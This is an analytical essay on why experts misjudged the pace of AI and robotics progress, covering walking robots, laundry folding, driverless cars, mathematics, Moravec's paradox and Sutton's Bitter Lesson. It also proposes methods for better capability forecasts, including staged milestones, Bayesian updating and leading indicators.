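The panel has continued to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that experts gave a 20.4 per cent chance, and superforecasters 20.5 per cent, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40 per cent. He was influenced by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. He also considered Moravec's paradox, which suggests that mathematics could be easier for a machine than it looks to a person.

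The panel's question is formally still open because the Clay institute has to recognise the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute took seven years in the one earlier case. A proof from November 2026 can't count before late 2028, so the low forecasts may be partly due to the rules. Mayland put the chance of success by 2027 at 2 per cent because of the two-year rule, and he will almost certainly be right on the formal question.

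He expected driverless taxis to provide 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts expected 7.3 per cent. He was more cautious because companies must build cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

Forecasts about home robots vary with the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people gave a combined 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). But 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of 61 specialists surveyed at the software company SoftServe thought robots would need at least five to ten years to become a normal part of daily life. Both groups could be right, because a cheap robot can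 be on sale long before most people want one. For example, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the 1X NEO humanoid, which is already on the market but comes with remote supervision for chores it can't do alone. MIT Technology Review found that it still needed an operator for most tasks.

### Go, proteins, weather and language

People also doubted that learning would work in fields other than robotics. In July 1997 the New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, about 19 years later, in March 2016. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of his time, told Wired in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten years, but it took less than two. Coulom knew far more about computer Go than Hut, and his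 forecast was off by far fewer years, but both forecast a wait at least five times as long as the actual one.

Another famous surprise came in protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements. The biologist Janet Thornton said afterwards that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. She was recalling how she had felt, gave no date, and already knew the result, so her remark is not a failed prediction, though it is often repeated as one.

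Predictions about machine learning in weather forecasting are better documented. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Martin Schultz and colleagues thought learned models might one day replace the physical equations forecasters use, but only after a number of fundamental breakthroughs. By 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physical model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 test measures. The European forecasting centre began running its own learned model every day in February 2025.

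Still, the doubt was partly right. These models learned from decades of past weather that physical models had helped reconstruct, and each forecast starts from an estimate of current weather made in a similar way. Schultz and colleagues were asking about replacing the whole system, but machine learning took over the forecasting step first and left much of the physical modeling in place. Similarly, Boston Dynamics' Spot kept its model-based controller underneath a learned policy.

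Language is the closest comparison to robotics because some critics argued that a program needs a body to understand the world. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a testable example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought that no text explained this and that even a much larger language model would therefore never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

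Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more carefully in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Correct answers from such a system don't settle whether they were right, because the two sides disagree about what would count as meaning. Being able to state that the cup will move with the table is also very different from being able to catch it when it slides off.

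### Optimism that failed and a doubt that lasted

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in November 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, and that they used AI throughout their work. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

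His correction separates a forecast about image recognition from a forecast about radiologists' jobs. Programs did become very good at finding particular things in particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result, so a forecast about image recognition is a poor guide to how soon hospitals could do without them. A fair record would list the two forecasts separately, because they had different outcomes.

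Doubts about neural networks also proved justified for years in predicting something from a table of figures, such as customer records, which is one of the most ordinary uses of machine learning. The usual method combines hundreds of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared this method with neural networks on 45 datasets in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). The trees still did better on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows, and were much faster to train.

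Doubt that neural networks would overtake tree-based models on tables of data has since weakened. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, which beat carefully tuned tree-based models on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A larger comparison later that year, TabArena, found that pretrained networks did best on small tables, while tree-based models remained strong competitors overall. A 2015 forecast that neural networks would not take over this work would have been right for about a decade. Few people discuss this because for most of that time there was no change to report.

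### Why remembered surprises give no base rate

People remember a prediction mainly when its outcome was dramatic. The famous doubts about machine learning are therefore a poor sample for estimating a base rate, which is the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way. Most of those doubts proved wrong, but that doesn't show that the next one will probably prove wrong too.

Suppose that experts made 200 predictions that learning would not do some job within ten years, and that 20 were wrong. Magazines and blogs retell 18 of the 20 errors, because they make good stories, but only five of the 180 correct predictions. Someone who collects the stories finds 23 predictions and calculates

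18 ÷ 23 = 78 per cent wrong

when the true figure is

20 ÷ 200 = 10 per cent wrong

The invented numbers only illustrate the problem, and nobody knows the real ones. A sceptic who collects stories about radiologists and driverless cars makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. A list of successes with a few failures added looks balanced but is still not a representative sample.

To build a fair list of predictions, researchers first choose a source before anyone looks at the outcomes. The source could be every question in a set of surveys, or every statement about the future in one robotics journal's review articles between two dates. The researchers then record each prediction's exact words, its date and any deadline. They set aside predictions too vague to grade, such as Hendrich's "far in the future", and report how many there were.

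Comparisons between fields also need to record what each prediction was about. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, from an annual investors' report, reviews a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, and the report marked its prediction as a miss. It added that its doubts about deployment might still prove right. Counting this as a failed doubt about robots' abilities would be a mistake, since the forecast was about investment.

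At least two people should grade each outcome without knowing who made the prediction, because it can be unclear whether a milestone has been met. Alexander counted a good high school essay as achieved in 2023, while the Rethink Priorities post, written in February of that year, did not. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent on two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, which one table marks as done and another as not done.

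A comparison of forecasts has to include tasks that AI has not yet achieved. Of the five tasks from the 2016 survey, AI has achieved only running and the two in mathematics, and by the paper's dates all three came early. Anyone who left out laundry and LEGO as unresolved would conclude that experts always underestimate AI. Statisticians who study survival have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the fact that a patient has lived at least ten years, for example, and a list of predictions can likewise record that laundry has taken at least 10.5 years.

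Predictions that succeed or fail together should not count as independent. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met five of the 2022 milestones at once, three months after the survey closed, so those five results are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

The expert surveys come closest to such a list, because Grace's team fixed the questions in advance, but only three of the 32 tasks are physical, which is too few to give a rate for robots. Brooks has publicly graded his own dated predictions every January, which is rare, but he chose the questions himself. On 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions that Alexander cites, Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points, but on the 56 questions about AI they beat it by only 0.88. That could mean AI is harder to forecast, or just that the site's AI questions are harder than its others.

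For physical work, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) offers a rate that does not depend on anyone's memory, because it starts from the tasks that make up American jobs. It estimates that robots can now do three quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, and that each year they have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not. If that pace continued, the quarter still out of reach would shrink in ten years to

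25 × 0.98¹⁰ = 20 per cent

of all physical tasks. The figure is an average over roughly fifty years, most of them before learned controllers worked on real robots, so it is a starting point that newer evidence could raise. It also counts a task as soon as a robot can do it somewhere. On cost, Anthropic finds robots competitive with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and estimates that the share would take 40 years to reach 10 per cent if prices keep falling as they have.

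## Why were the limits of learning misjudged?

Some critics were too pessimistic about learned walking, respondents to the 2016 survey were decades too pessimistic about mathematics, and car executives were too optimistic about driving. On manual tasks, the respondents predicted too early a date for laundry-folding robots, while Brooks and Holson, nine years later, underestimated what a robot could do with cameras and pincers. The table rates how well six common explanations account for these errors.

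| Explanation | Walking | Hands | Driving | Mathematics | Knowable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People took a limit of current methods for a limit of the field | Well | Partly | In reverse | Unclear | Yes, but not the timing |
| They treated the supply of data as fixed | Well | Well | No | Partly | Partly |
| An input they thought necessary had a substitute | Partly | Well | No | No | Often, with a cheap test |
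| Key parts came from other fields | Partly | Well | No | Well | Rarely |
| Cheaper hardware and more money changed the problem | Well | Well | No | Partly | Computing yes, investment no |
| The predictions were weaker than people remember | Well | Partly | No | No | Yes, by reading them |

The explanations do little for driving because they are nearly all reasons why a forecast might be too gloomy.

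### Current methods and current data

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) called it "exceptionally difficult" to apply deep reinforcement learning to real robots, mainly because the algorithms of the day needed many trials and a lot of tuning of their training settings. The same paper introduced an algorithm that taught a small four-legged robot to walk in a modest number of trials. A reader who remembered only the warning would have mistaken a limit of the existing algorithms for a limit of the field.

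People could have spotted this mistake at the time, because researchers were already reducing the number of trials that learning required. But they could not have known how long that work would take. Ha and colleagues trace reinforcement learning for walking robots back to 2000. Early researchers mostly used it to tune a few numbers in a hand-written controller. For almost twenty years, anyone who said that learning was not yet ready for walking robots would have been right.

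Executives at self-driving car companies made the opposite mistake, taking success on motorways as a sign that the remaining problems would soon be solved. The survey's forecasts for mathematics give dates but no reasons, so it is unclear whether the respondents were judging the difficulty of mathematics or the abilities of the programs that existed in 2016.

Estimates of how long a real robot would have to practise assumed that it gathers its own experience at the speed of real life, and fast simulators removed that limit for walking. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, made a similar assumption about robots in general. He wrote that developers can't really scrape robot data from the web and usually have to build it themselves. He wanted to see YouTube videos help with control, but thought this "a bit too far out". Within three years, Ma's team and Figure had both used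 recordings of people to make robots much more successful. Lambert had identified this approach but expected it to take longer, and said he hoped he was wrong.

Car companies could record as much ordinary traffic as they liked, so a shortage of data is a poor explanation for the delay in self-driving cars. But odd situations stay rare however many cars are on the road.

### Substitutes, borrowed parts and money

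Brooks thought dexterity needed touch, but a wrist camera supplied enough information for many tasks. Earlier, he recalls, everyone had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well, and the success of models trained on text alone astonished him. In both cases, people assumed that a machine would need whatever humans use.

An easy way to test such an assumption for robots is to have a person do the task using only the robot's sensors and hands. Holson could have learned from this test that the peanut butter task was feasible. The test can also reveal a limit, as it did in Beijing when robots under human control missed the nail. It helps less with driving, where the hard part was judgement in unusual situations. Companies still rely on remote staff for some of that judgement.

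Robotics also borrowed many of its most useful tools from other fields. Graphics processors came from video games, and vision-language networks and diffusion came from work on images and text. A roboticist who followed only robotics would have anticipated little of this. But borrowing can't be the whole explanation, because autonomous driving was among the first fields to benefit from better image recognition and still took longer than predicted. The robotics company Figure has since dropped the borrowed vision-language network from its household robot's training.

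Hardware mattered most for walking. Ha and colleagues explain that electric motors used to need high-ratio gears, whose friction prevented engineers from controlling a joint's force through the motor's current alone. Stronger motors with low gear ratios made this possible and also coped better with impacts. Computing improved too. Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough ground in 20 minutes. The earlier learned controllers they list for rough ground took 12 to 120 hours.

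A forecaster could have expected computing to get cheaper, but the investment boom was much harder to foresee. Even in 2023, Lambert was baffled by how much money was going into humanoid robots. Money is not a general explanation either, since Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors spent billions on driverless cars and then closed the projects.

Some of the original predictions did not make the errors attributed to them. Roy and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2021 that general learning techniques had "not yet" succeeded on real robots to the degree that specialised systems had. This defence doesn't apply to Brooks, who flatly ruled out current approaches, or to the executives who gave dates.

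### Is Moravec's paradox about evolution or data?

Moravec himself explained his paradox through evolution. He thought the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people are so good at seeing and moving that both feel easy, while reasoning feels hard because it is new to them.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this captures something important but needs repair. He estimates that storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds around 400 megabytes:

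100,000,000 megabytes ÷ 400 megabytes = 250,000

The genome is far too small to contain a trained brain, so Erdil concludes that evolution must have improved the brain's design and its way of learning, especially for skills that are both old and important for survival. He expected AI to automate mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning relatively early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. His forecast for mathematics was very accurate.

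The evolutionary explanation doesn't fit the order in which robots learned to run and to fold laundry. Animals were walking and running long before any of them used tools or cloth, so running should be the harder skill for a machine. But robots beat human running records before they could fold laundry at a shop assistant's speed. A defender could reply that folding also depends on sight and touch, which are very old, and that the races took place on closed courses. These objections weaken the counterexample, but the result still doesn't support the explanation.

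Physical Intelligence accepts the evolutionary story as a reason people can't program physical skills, because nobody has conscious access to how they do them. The company restates the paradox as a shortage of data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. A machine trained on the web therefore learns what a pan is but not how to scrub one.

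This version is more useful because it names something engineers can change. It also fits Physical Intelligence's household tests, in which a model without robot pretraining never succeeded. The company has a commercial interest in the idea that robot data is what is missing, but Figure's experiment with people's recordings also supports it. Data is a weaker explanation for mathematics, since the web has far more text about everyday life than about research-level proofs.

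Other critics doubt there is a paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that nobody had tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, are hard for both. AI researchers find these tasks uninteresting and seldom discuss them.

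Moravec's paradox can look like a law even if human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Suppose 100 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. If researchers ignore the first two groups, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The blog post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes much the same criticism, although its author still finds the observation useful.

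Narayanan also thinks Moravec's paradox gives people false comfort about robots. People used to cite computer vision as a standard example of something hard for machines, but they stopped after the breakthrough of 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

Narayanan goes too far in saying that the paradox has no predictive power, since it did better than the 2016 survey at predicting whether machines would master laundry or theorems first. His stronger argument is that reasoning is easy for machines mainly in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess.

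### Sutton and Brooks, March 2019

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had a different explanation for why experts misjudge learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, where large-scale search beat programs based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract.

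Sutton attributes the misjudgment to researchers working as if the available computation were constant. This is nearly true over a project of a few years, so adding human knowledge brings quick gains and satisfies the researcher. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge stops helping and may even hinder progress.

Six days later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human knowledge had only moved to other parts of the work, since people had designed the structure of image-recognition networks, chosen the training procedure and labelled the examples. One network still misread a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. Brooks thought no human would make this error, because people know that stop signs are red. He also objected to the amount of power used. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a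 human brain.

Walking robots provide Sutton's best evidence from robotics. In 2020, the learned controller for ANYmal still used a stepping motion that engineers had written. A year later, Rudin's team removed every part of the reward and commands that specified a gait, and made up for the loss with more simulated practice. The training also needed only one graphics processor, although Brooks had feared that learning would become too expensive for university departments.

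The same robot also supports Brooks's argument. Its engineers wrote nine reward terms, adjusted their weights and used a learned model of the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledged that someone has to design and tune the reward and the starting positions for each new task. For hands, much of the value of Ma's human videos came from how the team prepared them.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about what to count. Sutton compares how well methods perform in the long run, and he accepts that modern vision networks have some built-in structure. Brooks counts everything that people must do to make a method work. Sutton's argument therefore better explains why pessimists were wrong about walking, while Brooks's better explains why optimists were wrong about driving, which also required maps and remote staff. Sutton gives no dates, so his argument could not be used to predict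 when robots would learn a task such as folding laundry.

Extra computation helps most when a computer can generate and evaluate experience without waiting for the physical world. This is easy in chess and Go because their rules are exact.

### Where a computer can check the result

Narayanan suggests that the limits of machine reasoning may come partly from a lack of verifiers, or reliable ways to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments can't get equally quick and accurate feedback.

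Mathematics is an unusual kind of intellectual work because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Proof-checking programs existed well before 2016, so the survey's respondents could have seen this advantage, even if they couldn't have known when AI would use it.

A simulator gives walking a similar advantage, because it has the exact position and speed of every part of the robot and can score each step automatically. In Rudin's training, the program also counted it as a crash whenever a robot's body touched the ground and restarted that robot, so nobody had to watch.

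Folding is harder to check, partly because it is unclear what counts as progress. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with measuring progress by the time elapsed in each recording. Some people flatten a shirt much faster than others, so the same flat shirt can score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a robot learns very little from training on such scores.

Their solution was to have people mark when each stage of the job began and ended. The team then calculated the average share of the time that each stage took across all the recordings:

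progress = share of earlier stages + share of this stage × fraction of this stage completed

If flattening comes first and takes 40 per cent of the time on average, a freshly flattened shirt scores 0.4, however long the flattening took. Halfway through the next step, a fold that takes 20 per cent of the time on average, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A network learned to estimate this score from video, and the team used its estimates to give more weight to the useful parts of the demonstrations. The robot's success rate at folding a T-shirt rose from 8 to 83 per cent when the shirt started flat, and from 0 to 67 per cent when it started crumpled. Folding can therefore be checked, but people first had to define the stages and label them.

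Simulating the cloth is the other difficulty. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FabricBench*, explain that some simulators simply attach the cloth to the gripper, so a robot can succeed or fail because of the simulator's rules. Others calculate friction in a way that lets the cloth slide slowly out of the grip:

sliding speed = *ε* × (1 − √(1 − *ρ*))

Here *ε* is a small speed set in the software, and *ρ* is the load as a fraction of the maximum friction can hold. Real cloth does not slide until *ρ* reaches 1. In these simulators, cloth already slides at 0.29*ε* when *ρ* is 0.5. Engineers can raise the friction to slow the sliding, but then the cloth may stick to the finger when the gripper opens.

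Hu and colleagues fixed this by giving each contact an anchor point that moves only when the load exceeds the limit. Their simulator held and released cloth correctly in all 45 trials, while the other configurations they tested never did. Folding remained difficult, though, and none of six learned policies succeeded at the long T-shirt task more than 36 per cent of the time.

Driving falls between walking and folding in how easily performance can be measured. A computer can easily tell whether a car stayed in its lane, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes millions of miles of driving. This helps explain why good demonstrations came decades before a dependable service.

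Easy checking can't explain every success. Programs learned to label pictures and write fluent prose largely from examples, without an automatic judge of good writing. Robots also learned much of their skill at handling towels from recordings. Learning seems to need either an easy way to check results or a large supply of good examples, and neither was available for rare situations on the road.

### Is the gap with open-ended work growing?

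Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. AI agents received the main research questions from two unpublished papers, six days to work on them and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor data.

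The researchers acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions. The experiment is evidence of a gap, but a single round can't show that the gap is growing.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task can look impossible to verify because current models do it badly. It tested whether 12 models, released over about three years, could reproduce an AI safety experiment, and checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had almost nothing to grade.

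A task may look uncheckable only while machines are bad at it, which is a serious problem for forecasts based on verifiability. Folding a T-shirt, for example, looked harder to check before Chen's team divided it into stages.

### What do the explanations predict?

The evolutionary, data and verifiability explanations overlap on much of the past, but they suggest different things about tasks that machines still do badly.

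| Task | If evolution explains the difficulty | If data is the bottleneck | If checking is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold any garment from a crumpled heap | Late | Soon, with enough varied recordings | Sooner as simulators and progress scores improve |
| Find an object in a bag by touch | Very late | Late, until someone collects touch data | Fairly early, since success is obvious |
| Repair plumbing in an old house | Late | Late, because every house differs | Late, because each attempt is slow and costly |
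| Carry out open-ended research | Early | Late, if few records show how researchers choose what to try | Late |

Plumbing is a poor test because all three explanations predict that it will take a long time to automate. Research is a better test because Erdil's version of the evolutionary explanation puts it among the first jobs to be automated. The two rejected papers count slightly against him. The bag task would help to separate the data explanation from the checking explanation. If robots learned to search the bag by feel through practice alone, without a large collection of touch recordings, a shortage of recorded data could not have been the main obstacle.

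## How can the arrival of a physical capability be forecast better?

Forecasts of when a physical capability will arrive go wrong partly because a single forecast often covers several different events. Someone who says that robots will fold laundry by 2027 could mean that a robot will do it once on video, or that laundries will stop hiring people to do it. It helps to forecast four dates separately: the first demonstration, a repeatable laboratory result, success in places new to the robot, and routine use.

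### Four dates instead of one

Each event needs a test that people can apply without arguing. The thresholds below are only examples, but a forecaster should choose thresholds before the results come in.

| Event | A possible test | Folding laundry, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | One uncut video of a robot doing the job without human control | Passed by 2025 |
| Repeatable laboratory result | At least 95 per cent success in 100 trials in one place, counting every trial | Passed: Sunday Robotics folded 778 of 785 garments |
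| Success in unseen places | At least 90 per cent success in 30 buildings where the developers have collected no data | Not passed: Figure's robot folded all four towels in 62 per cent of trials |
| Routine use | A year of paid work by at least 100 robots, with published figures for human help | Not passed, though some robots fold customers' laundry |

Laundry also shows that these events can happen out of order. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Weave, whose robots were already folding customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Figure tried its robot in unfamiliar homes seven months later. Weave could supply recordings from its own robots for training, and its remote staff stepped in when a fold went wrong. Waymo likewise maps a city before it offers rides there. A forecast of routine use should therefore state where the machine will work and how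 much human help it may have.

Plans for routine use often come with a condition. GXO, a logistics company, may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Suppose a forecaster gives the trials a 60 per cent chance of success and, if they succeed, a 50 per cent chance that at least 500 robots will be at work by 2030. The chance of reaching 500 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Shipment figures are a poor substitute for such an estimate because most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*.

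### Has anyone measured the obstacle?

People who forecast a late date usually have an obstacle in mind. It is worth asking whether anyone has measured it and what could take its place.

| Supposed obstacle | Measured or presumed? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Robots need to sense force to use a key | Presumed | A camera on the wrist |
| Learning takes too many trials on a real robot | Measured, for the algorithms of the time | Fast simulation |
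| A good model needs many robot recordings | Measured, for one model | Recordings of people |
| The gripper is too wide for a shirt sleeve | Measured, for one gripper | A smaller gripper |
| Odd situations on the road confuse the car | Measured | Remote staff, some of the time |

Holson had only assumed that the key required force sensing. The gripper that would not fit into a sleeve was a real obstacle, but it justified predicting a late date only for robots with that gripper.

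Measurements can also go out of date. In 2025 Physical Intelligence found that its π0.5 model did much worse without recordings from other robots, which suggested that a good model needed a lot of robot data. A year later Generalist trained the base version of its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, with no robot data. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each of several simple tasks.

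### How far should a surprise change a forecast?

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's confidence. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that robots need touch sensing for tasks such as using a key. She thinks rapid success without touch sensors has a 2 per cent chance if she is right and a 30 per cent chance if she is wrong. The 2 per cent allows for a misleading video or a task that was easier than it sounded. Three months later, a robot without touch sensors does the task.

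confidence afterwards = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.016 ÷ 0.076 = 0.21

Her confidence should fall from 80 to about 21 per cent. The answer depends heavily on what she assumed:

| Confidence before | Chance of rapid success if touch is necessary | Chance if it is not | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 30% | 21% |
| 95% | 2% | 30% | 56% |
| 60% | 2% | 30% | 9% |
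| 80% | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 30% | 6% |

Two people can therefore watch the same robot and reasonably disagree afterwards. Before the result, each should write down how likely success would be on each of the two views, because it is easy to decide later that success was likely all along. The forecaster would have learned much less from a failure. She expected no rapid success on either view, so three months without one would have raised her confidence only to 85 per cent.

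A demonstration is much weaker evidence about routine use. Suppose she claims that robots need touch to open strangers' doors reliably, thousands of times. Even if she is right, a robot without touch might well open one door on video, so she might put the chance of a successful video at 20 per cent if touch is necessary and 30 per cent if it is not. The same video then lowers her confidence only from 80 to 73 per cent.

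She should also avoid counting related successes as independent evidence. Physical Intelligence's robots did eleven of Holson's tasks, but all eleven relied on cameras and the same pretrained model. If she treated two of those successes as independent, each with a 2 per cent chance if her view was right and a 30 per cent chance if it was wrong, her confidence in that view would fall below 2 per cent.

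### Numbers that move before the capability does

The amount of data a robot needs for a new task is a good early sign, because it largely determines how cheaply a company can add another task. Most of Physical Intelligence's household tasks took up to nine hours of recordings in December 2025, and tasks for Generalist's GEN-1 took about one hour in April 2026. The tasks were different, so this is not evidence of a ninefold improvement. Generalist's comparison of models on the same tasks is more informative. Average success without pretraining was 19 per cent. In servicing robot vacuum cleaners, success rose from 2 per cent without pretraining to 50 per cent with Generalist's previous model and 99 per cent with GEN-1. Generalist acknowledges that success on some other tasks is below 99 per cent.

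Success rates in unseen settings are most informative when developers also report the rates in familiar ones. In the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), one robot succeeded 58 per cent of the time in the workspace where it had trained, but 24 per cent when the robot, workspace or object placement changed. Another folded towels successfully 67 per cent of the time in a familiar setting and 43 per cent in an unfamiliar one. These changes in setting were modest compared with moving to a stranger's house.

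Figure appears to have narrowed this gap. Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the previous model had at a single site where it had trained, and it used half as much data to adapt to the chores, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A forecaster tracking the gap would have had good reason to predict earlier success in unseen places.

The time between human interventions is the best sign that a robot is nearing routine use, but companies report it in different ways. Weave found that interventions per load of laundry halved when Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in pretraining. Ultra, which makes robots that pack online orders, reports a full warehouse shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They might have stepped in once for 17 minutes or a hundred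 times for ten seconds each. Frequent interruptions would make it much harder for one person to look after many robots, so companies should report the number of interventions and their length.

Better simulators should also come before better robots, since they make testing and training cheaper. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its learned simulator, which generates what a robot's cameras would see next, ranked eight policies almost as a real-robot leaderboard did, with a correlation of 0.989. The whole test took 100 hours of processor time. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates for general object handling, and 0.84 for total scores across all its tasks.

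A simulator's results can correlate highly with real results even when its success rates are wrong. If every policy succeeded exactly half as often in simulation as in reality, the correlation would be 1. Agreement on success may not extend to other behaviour. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found only partial agreement between simulated and real robots on breaches of safety rules.

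### Do robot abilities appear suddenly?

Early signs are of little use if abilities arrive without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues described such abilities in language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

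In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps might come from the choice of measure, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many tests gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. When Schaeffer's team used measures that gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out a simple version of the mathematics. If a model gets each word or word fragment right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for an answer with *T* of them

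chance that the whole answer is right = *p*ᵀ

If an answer has 20 fragments, a model that gets each fragment right 80 per cent of the time produces a perfect answer only 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy per fragment, 12 per cent of its answers are perfect, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent are. Steady improvement on the fragments therefore looks like a sudden jump when only perfect answers are counted.

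*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern in 19 language models. Their scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a certain level, then rose sharply. But a formula fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the stronger models' performance at every intermediate step. It failed only at the final step, a simple division, probably because earlier errors had built up.

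Other researchers think some jumps are real. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appeared when a model's prediction error fell to a certain level, and that this threshold remained when they used continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. When its researchers trained the same small model repeatedly with different random starting numbers, some runs learned a concept and others did not. Larger models were more likely to learn it, so a jump could appear in a different place in each series of training runs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare, and that general capabilities tend not to jump this way.

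Robot tests are especially likely to produce apparent jumps, because most chores have several steps and researchers often count only complete successes. On *LADDER* (2026), a set of long simulated tasks, one policy succeeded 27 per cent of the time with two subgoals and never with five. A better system, which directed the policy and checked its work, managed 58 per cent with two subgoals and 8 per cent with five. If its chance of achieving each subgoal had been the same and independent, it would have completed five about 26 per cent of the time:

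√0.584 = 0.764

0.764⁵ = 0.26

All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains only part of the fall. The later subgoals may have been harder, or small early errors may have left objects in awkward places. The better system still made partial progress on tasks with up to ten subgoals, and a forecaster who looked only at complete successes would have missed that progress.

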